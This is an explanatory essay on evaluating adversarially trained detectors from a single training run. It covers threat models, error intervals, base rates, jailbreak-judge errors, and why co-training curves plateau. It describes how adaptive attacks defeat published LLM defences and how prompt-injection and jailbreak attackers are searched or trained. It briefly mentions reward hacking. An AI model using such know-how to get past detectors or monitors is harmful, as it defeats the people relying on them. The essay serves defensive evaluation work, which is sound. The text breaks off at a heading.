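# Judging claims of adversarial robustness from a single training run

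## The claim that a detector converges, and the terms needed to judge it

In machine learning, a detector is a model that labels an input or a behaviour as attack or benign, as spam filters and malware scanners do. A detector has adversarial robustness to the extent that it keeps labelling correctly when someone chooses the inputs to make it fail. Real attackers change their methods once a detector starts catching them, so researchers often train the detector against an attacker, usually another model, that also keeps changing. Papers on such training often report that the detector "converges" to some high accuracy, and the evidence is frequently a single training run.

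An invented claim of this kind will serve as the running example:

> After 40 rounds of training against an adaptive attacker, our detector converges to 96% accuracy.

Suppose the researchers, who are also invented, trained once and tested the finished detector on 500 attacks from the last-round attacker and 500 benign cases. It labelled 960 of the 1,000 correctly. That 96% figure may be accurate, but a reader can take the sentence to mean at least three different things, and the experiment gives much better evidence about some of them than others.

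Similar training schemes have appeared in different areas. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) hardens an AI agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trains detectors of state-sponsored influence operations on Twitter. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to spot responses that earn a high score from an imperfect scoring system without deserving it. The invented claim is cruder than any of these, since all three papers mention repeated experiments or several seeds.

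### The training loop

The detector and the attacker are both models, and each starts with initial weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. One round then runs as follows.

1. The attacker generates a batch of attacks aimed at the current detector.
2. The detector labels those attacks, mixed in with benign cases.
3. The training program compares the labels with the truth and adjusts the detector's weights to make such errors rarer.
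4. The program also adjusts the attacker's weights, so that attacks like the ones that slipped through become more likely.

All 40 rounds are one training run, which yields one detector. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, the seed set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the training data, while everything else stayed the same. In an adversarial run, the seed also influences which attacks the attacker finds early, and therefore what the detector learns from. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. If the researchers save both models every round, one run gives them 40 detectors and 40 attackers, and the 96% comes from one detector and one attacker.

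An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to the particular detector it faces. The attacker in the loop does this during training, and because it learns in the same run as the detector, it is a co-trained attacker. By the time of the test it has stopped changing. In round 40 the attacker generated its batch at step 1 and the detector trained on that batch at step 3, so the finished detector has already trained against the attacker that now tests it. Once the detector is in use, the order reverses, and attackers can study the finished detector and respond to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce this situation in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

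Two error rates describe the test more fully than accuracy does. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector passes as benign, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags as attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and benign cases,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

If 30 of the running example's 40 errors are missed attacks and 10 are false alarms, the miss rate is 6% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Any other split of the 40 errors would give the same 96% accuracy. Some systems have no separate detector, so the protected model itself has to resist attacks. For these systems, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

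### What the loop is trying to solve

In mathematical terms the loop attempts a minimax problem: find the detector that does best when the attacker does its worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard form in deep learning, and traced formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

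$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal D$, and $y$ is its true label. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker picks a change $\delta$ from a set $\mathcal S$ of allowed changes and adds it to the input. Mądry and colleagues worked with images and let the attacker shift every pixel by a small amount.

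A detector calls for a slight variation, because in the usual case nobody tampers with the benign inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{benign}}\big[L(\theta,x,\text{benign})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal A(g)} L(\theta,a,\text{attack})\Big]$$

where $g$ is something the attacker wants to bring about and $\mathcal A(g)$ contains every permitted attack that would do it. The first term keeps the problem honest, since without it a detector that flags everything would be optimal.

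If training drove the second term close to zero, the result would amount to a guarantee. The loss would be small for every permitted attack, including those that nobody has thought of yet. But training never computes the inner maximum. It computes the loss on the attacks that the attacker found, and

$$L(\theta, a_{\text{found}}, \text{attack}) \;\le\; \max_{a\in\mathcal A(g)} L(\theta, a, \text{attack}).$$

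Suppose a detector faces three permitted attacks and assigns them probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 of being attacks. Under the usual logarithmic loss, $-\ln p$, the losses are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.92. An attacker that has found only the first two would put the worst loss at 0.05, when it is actually 0.92. An attacker that misses the most damaging attack always underestimates the worst loss, which makes the detector look more robust than it is.

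One of several reasons attackers fall short of the maximum is that there are usually too many allowed changes to check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but finding the exact worst case would require an optimal attack or a check of every allowed change, which is usually intractable.

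The search is also local. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random permitted point, moves repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Such a search can stop at a low peak in the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere. They checked for this by restarting from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks they reached had very similar loss values, with no outliers. That is decent evidence that their approximation was good for their problem, though they conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. This evidence carries over poorly to text, where an attacker picks among discrete words and cannot move gradually from one attack to the next. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable and generally recommend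 methods that work on the text directly.

In a co-training loop, the attacker also gets a limited number of updates before the detector changes again, so each update is only what Tian and Rizoiu call "a partial best response".

### What a threat model fixes

The set $\mathcal A(g)$ has to exclude something, since an attacker who can overwrite the detector's weights always wins. A threat model defines which attackers a claim covers, and it must specify their goal, knowledge, permitted actions and budget. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as an integral part of the defence because, without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to falsify.

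The attacker's goal determines which errors count. For a malware scanner, the error that matters is usually a malicious program labelled benign, but an attacker who wants to overwhelm the security staff with false alarms calls for a different test. Success rates therefore cannot be compared directly across goals or threat models, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes for attacks on robots and similar systems.

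An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they can inspect the whole model, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness used at test time, and the right to send queries. The knowledge an attacker is assumed to have makes a large difference to the result. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against attackers without direct access. Security researchers mostly prefer the pessimistic assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, that the attacker knows how the defence works and that only something small and replaceable, like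 an encryption key, is secret.

What an attacker is allowed to do depends on the domain. In image work, the attacker may typically change a picture only within a fixed distance of the original, while a malware author may rewrite any amount of the program as long as it still does its damage.

Researchers disagree most about the attacker's budget. GCG, a widely used automated attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Nasr and colleagues give the attacker large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They would not credit a defence with cryptographic-style security if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) instead includes computational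 effort in the definition of an attacker, and argues that practical limits make the model of an attack more realistic. Both positions seem workable if a paper states the attacker's budget. A limit on queries per account is realistic for a service that closes an account after 100 flagged messages, but no query limit applies to a detector whose weights anyone can download.

In the running example, the phrase "an adaptive attacker" specifies almost none of this. A version specific enough to be proved wrong might read: the attacker wants the detector to pass a harmful instruction as benign; it sees the detector's label but no scores or weights; it may send any text of up to 200 words that still carries the instruction; and it has 10,000 queries per attack. The phrase also describes the attacker used in training, and the one used in testing can be weaker. The survey *Towards Safe World Models*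 (2026) classifies any study that tries only a fixed attack on a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and states that such a study cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can iterate.

### Three readings of the claim

The narrowest reading of the claim, the match reading, is that *this checkpoint beat this attacker*. Let $D_1$ be the detector from the one run, $A_1$ its last-round attacker, and $\text{acc}(D_1, A_1)$ the detector's accuracy on attacks from $A_1$ together with benign cases. The experiment measured exactly this quantity, and the remaining doubt is whether another 500 attacks and 500 benign cases from the same sources would give a similar figure. Checking this requires more test cases, which are usually easy to get.

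A security team would want the claim to mean that *this checkpoint withstands attackers under the threat model*. The relevant quantity is then

$$\min_{A\in\mathcal T} \text{acc}(D_1, A),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of attackers that the threat model allows. More cases from $A_1$ hardly touch it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an adversary looks for the failure directly. What has to be repeated is the attack. The researchers freeze $D_1$ and let different attackers, with different methods, each try to get past it. The evidence is lopsided, because one attack that reliably gets through refutes the claim, and failed attacks only make it more plausible.

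Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models with methods they tuned to each one, and their results show how far the match reading and the security reading can differ. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A good score against a weaker attacker is therefore poor evidence about a stronger one. The 90% figure is not an estimate of the chance that the invented detector fails, because the defences differ in kind and few resemble it.

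Then there is the reading that *this training method reliably yields such detectors*. The present tense of "our detector converges" invites it, since the verb sounds like a regularity when the researchers watched it happen once. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, draw the distinction as one between an artifact, the particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure behind BERT, a widely used language model, they trained it 25 times and varied only the initial weights and the order of the data. If $L(S)$ is the performance of the model from seed $S$, the procedure's expected performance and its estimate from $n$ seeds are

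$$\theta_{\text{method}} = \mathbb{E}_S[L(S)], \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{method}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat L(S_j).$$

With $n = 1$, the estimate is a single number, and we can't compute its spread across seeds from the data. The method reading therefore needs more training runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends that these runs ideally vary the data sampling and the hyperparameters (the settings researchers pick before training) as well as the seed. The 40 checkpoints from the invented run can't replace additional runs, because they share one seed and one training history.

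A single run can mislead even with no attacker involved. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports a prediction task on which, at the worst training-set size, a single-seed result had only a 14% chance of landing within 10% of the average over repeated runs. Variance peaked at that size, so the figure is not typical. Researchers still stop at one run largely because repeated runs take so much computing time. Each of the 25 BERT runs, for example, took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips.

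In adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, a new seed produces a new attacker as well as a new detector. Five runs therefore give $\text{acc}(D_1, A_1)$ through $\text{acc}(D_5, A_5)$, with each detector facing a different attacker. If all five accuracies are near 96%, the method appears to reliably produce detectors that beat the attackers they trained with. The detectors may all be strong, or the attackers may all be weak in the same way, and the five accuracies are consistent with either explanation. If "such detectors" means detectors that are secure under the threat model, each of the five must also face the wider set of attackers. With four attack methods, this requires 20 attacks.

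## What a final detection accuracy measures

Even the match reading of the running example leaves some doubt, because a fresh set of test cases from the same sources would probably shift the 96% a little. Standard statistical methods can estimate the likely size of that shift if the test cases are independent.

### Sampling error

Score each test case 1 if the detector labels it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the detector's true accuracy, meaning the figure it would reach on an endless supply of cases from the same sources, and let $\hat p$ be its measured accuracy on $n$ cases. A single score has variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between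 $\hat p$ and $p$. Nobody knows $p$, so the usual practice is to put $\hat p$ in its place:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{1000}} \approx 0.0062.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and calculates the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the running example, the interval is 94.8% to 97.2%.

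Putting $\hat p$ in place of $p$ works badly near 0% and 100%. A detector that labels all 20 of 20 cases correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to this method for small tests, and one of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains every value of $p$ that lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of the measured accuracy, with the standard error computed from $p$ itself:

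$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic inequality in $p$, and its solution is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}.$$

For 960 correct out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 94.6% to 97.0%, almost the same as before. The choice of method matters more for small tests. For 20 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

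The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are less certain than the accuracy, because each is calculated from only 500 cases. With 30 misses and 10 false alarms, the Wilson interval runs from 4.2% to 8.4% for the miss rate and from 1.1% to 3.6% for the false-alarm rate.

A detector that catches every attack in a test can still have a positive miss rate. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of 300 independent attacks is $(1-m)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $m$ is about 1%. A perfect score on 300 attacks is therefore compatible with any miss rate up to about 1%. For $n$ attacks the limit is roughly $3/n$ (the rule of three), because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 independent attacks with no misses.

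All these intervals account only for chance in the selection of test cases, not for how the accuracy might change with a different training run or a stronger attacker.

### Near-duplicate attacks

The running example's 500 attacks are probably not independent. They all come from one model, which training has pushed towards whatever recently got past the detector, so many may be rewordings of a few tricks. Suppose the attacker has 50 tricks and words each in 10 ways. If the detector catches or misses all 10 wordings of a trick together, the test contains only 50 independent observations of the miss rate. If 3 of the 50 tricks get through, the measured miss rate is still 6%, but the Wilson interval now runs from 2% to 16%.

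Usually the wordings of a trick will agree more often than chance without agreeing every time. If each trick appears $m$ times and the outcomes of two wordings have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 500 attacks provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The same correction applies to the rule of three. If a detector catches all 300 attacks, but they consist of 30 tricks in 10 interchangeable wordings each, the rule only gives an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate.

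Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test results. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the score on case $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the average score over the whole test. For scores of 0 and 1, his formula then simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i d_{i,c}\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the sum. Deviations with the same sign accumulate and those with opposite signs largely cancel, so the standard error grows when cases in the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together. If every cluster holds a single case, the result is the ordinary standard error. When Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each maths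 question in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Repeated outputs for one test item also form a cluster, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing such evaluations, includes this case. An attacker that writes ten attacks for each goal therefore produces at most one cluster per goal.

The correction is unreliable when there is little data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals from small tests were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in had the right coverage at every test size. Researchers also have to know what makes attacks similar, which can be hard to guess.

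In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In one family of attacks, the prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the suffix, a string of odd text at the end. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts. When the researchers redrew the bank for one language model and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection rate for this family ranged from 0% to 100%. Prompts that are detected or missed together like this provide little more evidence than a single observation, even if there are hundreds of them.

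The shared attack construction, rather than the shared request, seems to have made detection results correlated across prompts. On another model, Llama-3, the detection rate was 0.2% for the original prompts and only 0.7% for 850 prompts that used the same attack template with 850 different requests. Removing the suffixes raised it to 97%. Anyone who clustered these prompts by request would have counted 850 independent cases and got an interval that was far too narrow.

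### Misses, false alarms and base rates

On the running example's balanced test, a strict setting that misses 2% of attacks and flags 6% of benign cases scores 96%, and so does a lenient setting that misses 6% and flags 2%. The two behave very differently once attacks are rare. Suppose that only one case in 100 is an attack, and look at 10,000 cases:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
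| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 98 | 94 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 benign cases | 594 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 98.0% |

The strict setting catches four more attacks and raises 396 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra attack. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that flagged nothing would score 99%.

The share of correct flags comes from Bayes' theorem. If a fraction $\pi$ of all cases are attacks, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

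$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When attacks are rare, $1-\pi$ is close to 1, and even a small $f$ can outweigh the first term of the denominator. People tend to overlook $\pi$ when they judge such figures intuitively, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this to software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. Each day, his hypothetical site produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, which leave traces in ten records each. If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 innocent records, 66% of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

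In this calculation, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70%, with one false alarm per 100,000, only lowers the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms if half or more were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Some detectors block messages automatically, without involving staff. Their false alarms affect ordinary users, so the tolerable rate depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked message does.

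### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

The strict and lenient settings could belong to the same detector. Many detectors score each case and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The 96% figure describes one threshold, which may not suit anyone who wants to use the detector. It is more useful to decide first how many false alarms are tolerable, set the threshold accordingly, and report the share of attacks the detector then catches.

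Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this in a neighbouring field, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. This is the same statistical task as a detector's, except that the attacker does the detecting. One simple method guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the example is low. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but with the threshold set to allow 0.1% false positives, it identified 0% of the training examples, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Carlini and colleagues preferred this way of reporting to the share of positives that are correct, partly because it doesn't depend on how common members are, which is often unknown. The frequency of attacks on a deployed detector is often unknown too, but a reader who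 has both error rates can put in their own $\pi$. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later membership inference paper, treats the focus on low false-positive rates as the field's convention.

For jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues reported AUROC and the detection rate at false-alarm limits of 5% and 1%, across twelve attack families and four language models. AUROC, a popular summary of performance across all thresholds, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 and caught an average of 74% of attacks at the 5% limit, but 17% at the 1% limit. At the 1% limit, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any of the models. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detector, so one who did would presumably get through more often.

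A false-alarm rate also depends on where the benign cases come from. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, found that one filter flagged over 20% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, while another flagged less than 5%. If the running example's 500 benign cases were unusually easy, the lenient setting's 2% could rise to 10% in use. At one attack per 100 cases, the share of flags that are correct would then drop from 32% to about 9%.

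The researchers would also need more benign cases to report detection accuracy at a low false-alarm budget. A 1% false-alarm rate on 500 cases is five false alarms, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. At a budget of 0.1%, the expected number of false alarms in 500 cases is 0.5.

### Repeated attempts

So far the strict setting has looked worse, because of its many false alarms. Its advantage appears when attackers can try again after a failure. If each try independently gets past the detector with probability $m$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

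$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

An attacker who tries 20 times has about a 33% chance of getting at least one attack past the strict setting and about a 71% chance with the lenient one. Where a single success does serious damage, such as making an AI agent leak a password, the lenient setting's four extra misses per 100 attacks may well matter more than hundreds of false alarms.

However, the formula can be wrong in either direction, because real tries are rarely independent. Attack goals usually differ in difficulty. Suppose the detector misses 60% of attacks for 10% of goals and catches every attack for the rest. The average miss rate is still 6%, but 20 tries at a randomly chosen goal succeed only about 10% of the time, rather than the 71% the formula gives, because extra tries don't help when the detector catches every attack. Whenever the miss rate varies between goals, applying the formula to the average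 overstates the chance of success. Near-duplicate tries have a similar effect, because if the first wording of a trick fails, the other nineteen probably fail too.

An attacker who learns from failures raises the chance instead. If the attacker's chance under the strict setting starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is about 92%, against 33% under independence. The defender can also respond, for example by closing an account at its third flagged message. An attacker with one account then has only a 17% chance of getting past the lenient setting before the account is closed, though many attackers can open another account.

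Researchers can avoid these assumptions about independence by testing repeated attempts directly. They would pick a set of goals, give the attacker 20 tries at each, and report the share of goals reached at least once. The goals are then the independent units, so 500 tries at 25 goals count as only 25 observations. Estimating the figure from single tries is harder. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a model with separate levels for the test items and the tries within each item, but say they don't know how best to build a conventional interval for it.

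### Errors in the labels

All of this assumes that the 500 texts labeled as attacks really are attacks. An attacker model can easily produce a text that no longer carries the harmful instruction. If that text is still labeled an attack, the test counts a miss when the detector correctly passes it and a success when the detector wrongly flags it.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The detector's true accuracy on these cases is 98% if all 20 are among the 40 recorded errors, and 94% if all 20 are among the 960 recorded successes. This range is wider than the Wilson interval, and a larger test with the same share of wrong labels would not narrow it. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, most of them fall on cases it got right, so the measured accuracy is too low. It is worse if the detector was trained on labels from the same judge that marks the test, because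 it can learn the judge's mistakes and the test then counts them as correct.

In jailbreak research the judge is usually another language model, which reads a response and decides whether the attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two datasets. The best one, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, so its disagreement rate was higher than the 4% error rate in the running example. The human labels were imperfect too, since the three annotators of one dataset sometimes disagreed. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks in that dataset as successes. If this rate held elsewhere, a defence that stopped every attack would still show an attack success rate of about 6%.

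Base rates also affect how to interpret a judge's accuracy. In the second dataset, only 73 of 330 responses were real successes. A judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test collection, was 85.5% accurate on that dataset, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled as successes were real successes.

Repeated attempts make judge errors much worse, because each try is another chance for the judge to record a false success. With a 5.8% error rate and 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is about 70%, even if no try really works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the same effect in real attacks. The study collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four language models under several kinds of attack, including one that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. One automated judge had already classified every response as harmful. By the study's counts, people found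 only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). On a balanced selection of these responses, other judges did on average only slightly better than chance. This test is severe because it leaves out the easy refusals that the first judge had already recognised, so it is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses.

The study's remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 50% becomes 11%. This removes false successes but doesn't add back the real ones that the judge missed. Precision also depends on what counts as harm. The study's human labellers counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. When Tehabsim and colleagues required harmful content that someone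 could act on, only 3 of 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful met the standard.

In the running example, people could read all 40 recorded errors. They would also need to read a random sample of the other 960 cases, because any mistakes the detector shares with the judge would be among them.

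## What the training curve plots and why it flattens

The word "converges" in the running example describes a curve. Suppose the researchers plotted accuracy after every round, and it stayed near 96% from round 25 onwards. In ordinary training, where the test stays the same, a plateau like this means the model has stopped improving on it. In this example the attacker changes every round, so each point on the curve comes from a different test.

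### Two models change between points

Let $D_t$ and $A_t$ be the detector and the attacker after $t$ rounds. The curve plots $\text{acc}(D_t, A_t)$, and the change from one point to the next has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{acc}(D_{t+1},A_t)-\text{acc}(D_t,A_t)}_{\text{effect of the detector's update}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{acc}(D_{t+1},A_{t+1})-\text{acc}(D_{t+1},A_t)}_{\text{effect of the attacker's update}}$$

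The first part is usually positive and the second usually negative. If the detector gains six points in each round and the attacker takes six back, the line is flat while both models keep changing. If neither model learns anything, the line is just as flat. Researchers can tell these cases apart by also recording the middle reading, $\text{acc}(D_{t+1},A_t)$, which costs one extra test per round. (It can't show whether the two models are making progress or going round in circles, a problem for the next section.)

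The height of the curve also depends on when the researchers measure accuracy. Suppose each detector update raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, and each attacker update lowers it back to 90%. The curve is flat at 96% if they measure after the detector's updates, and flat at 90% if they measure after the attacker's. The running example's figure shows accuracy after the detector's updates. Because attackers can respond to a finished detector, the lower line is closer to what a security team needs to know, but it still reflects only one round of attacker response.

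The CODEL experiments use the order that makes the defender look worse. In each round, Yang and colleagues let their attacker search for attacks on the current defender, record the share that succeed, and only then update the defender. Other schedules mix the two kinds of reading. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to write jailbreaks for another, updating the attacker twice for every defender update. Every second reading therefore came right after a defender update, and the others came after the attacker had been updated once against the new defender.

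A curve can also look flat because the test is too small to show a slope. With 1,000 cases per round, the standard error of each point is about 0.62 percentage points. The slope of a straight line fitted to the last ten rounds is then uncertain by about 0.13 points per round in either direction. A fall in accuracy of more than a point over those rounds might therefore be indistinguishable from no change.

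### Real resistance or a stalled attacker

Researchers who report a plateau usually hope that the detector has learned to resist attacks and that the attacker has nothing left to find. Yang and colleagues argue for this by running their prompt-injection loop in three ways.

| Which side changes | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
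| Defender only, against a fixed attack suite | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Without the last row, the fall to 3.2% could mean that the attacker was too weak to improve against anything. The other two rows show that curves from different attackers are a poor basis for comparing defenders. The defender trained on the fixed suite had the lower curve, but on AgentDojo's separate test tasks 9.7% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.2% for the co-trained defender. Yang and colleagues attribute the slower, noisier fall in the first row to continued pressure from the attacker, which they also see as the reason their defender generalises.

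There is a rival explanation, which is that the attacker stalled as the defender improved. The attacker-only run doesn't rule this out, because that attacker faced a defender that never got any harder. The details of the search make stalling plausible. A language model proposes attacks, and a search tree for each task decides which branch of the attack space to try next. The search picks the branch with the highest value of

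$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{tries}}\times\text{delay} \;+\; 1.414\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{tries at the parent branch})}{\text{tries}}}.$$

The delay runs from 0 to 1 and measures how long a compromised agent carries on normally before it serves the attacker. The second term favours branches that the search has explored less. If no attack on a task has ever worked, the first term is zero everywhere and only the second term guides the search, but it contains no information about what might work. Against a strong defender, new successes become rare. The search makes 15 attacks per task in each round, so a success rate of 3.2% means an average of 0.48 successes per task, and more than half of the tasks must have had none in the final round.

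The tree does keep successes from earlier rounds, but these came against earlier defenders. If a branch succeeded in 10 of 15 tries against them, its recorded success rate is 67%. After 15 straight failures against the current defender, which use up all the task's tries for a round, the recorded rate is still 33%. The search will eventually abandon such a branch, as Yang and colleagues intend, and the second term speeds this up. But training stops after at most 12 rounds, which may be too soon for this to happen.

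A direct test would freeze the final defender, restart the search with an empty tree and a larger budget, and see whether attack success climbs as it did in the attacker-only run. Yang and colleagues report no such restart. They did test the finished defender with AutoDojo and ASPI, two outside suites that adapt their attacks to the defence they face. These succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, less often than against any other defence in the comparison. Both rates are well above the 3.2% at the end of the curve, although the suites use different attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The resistance therefore looks partly real, but the last point of the curve seems to overstate it. It is also unclear how much the curves would vary between runs, because Yang and colleagues averaged three repetitions for their main comparison but don't say how many runs the curves are based on.

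### No successes to learn from

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can run out of information even more abruptly. In each iteration, Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a judge model marked every attack as a success ($r_i = 1$) or a failure ($r_i = 0$). The training program then gave attack $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+10^{-6}},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 16 attacks on the same request. A positive weight makes an attack more likely in future and a negative weight makes it less likely. If all 16 attacks fail, every $r_i$ equals the mean, every weight is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

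If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, all 16 fail with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. This is 37% when $p$ is 6%, 85% when $p$ is 1%, and 98% when $p$ is 0.1%. So the better a detector gets at stopping the attacker's current attacks, the less the attacker can learn about finding others. Tava's program also skipped the attacker's update if fewer than 64 attacks had a nonzero weight, meaning fewer than four requests had mixed results. If all requests were equally hard, the expected number of mixed requests would drop below four once the success rate fell under about 0.3%. The attacker is then in effect fixed, and the curve will stay flat no matter how many untried attacks would work.

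Researchers can check for this by recording how many attacks carry a nonzero weight in each round. In Tava's three experiments, the count was between about 1,170 and 1,490 out of 1,536, so the attackers had plenty to learn from. If the count had collapsed just before the plateau, the plateau would be weak evidence of resistance. One remedy is to use a detector that outputs a score, so the attacker can get partial credit for attacks that lower the score without getting through, and learn from them.

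### An attacker that repeats itself

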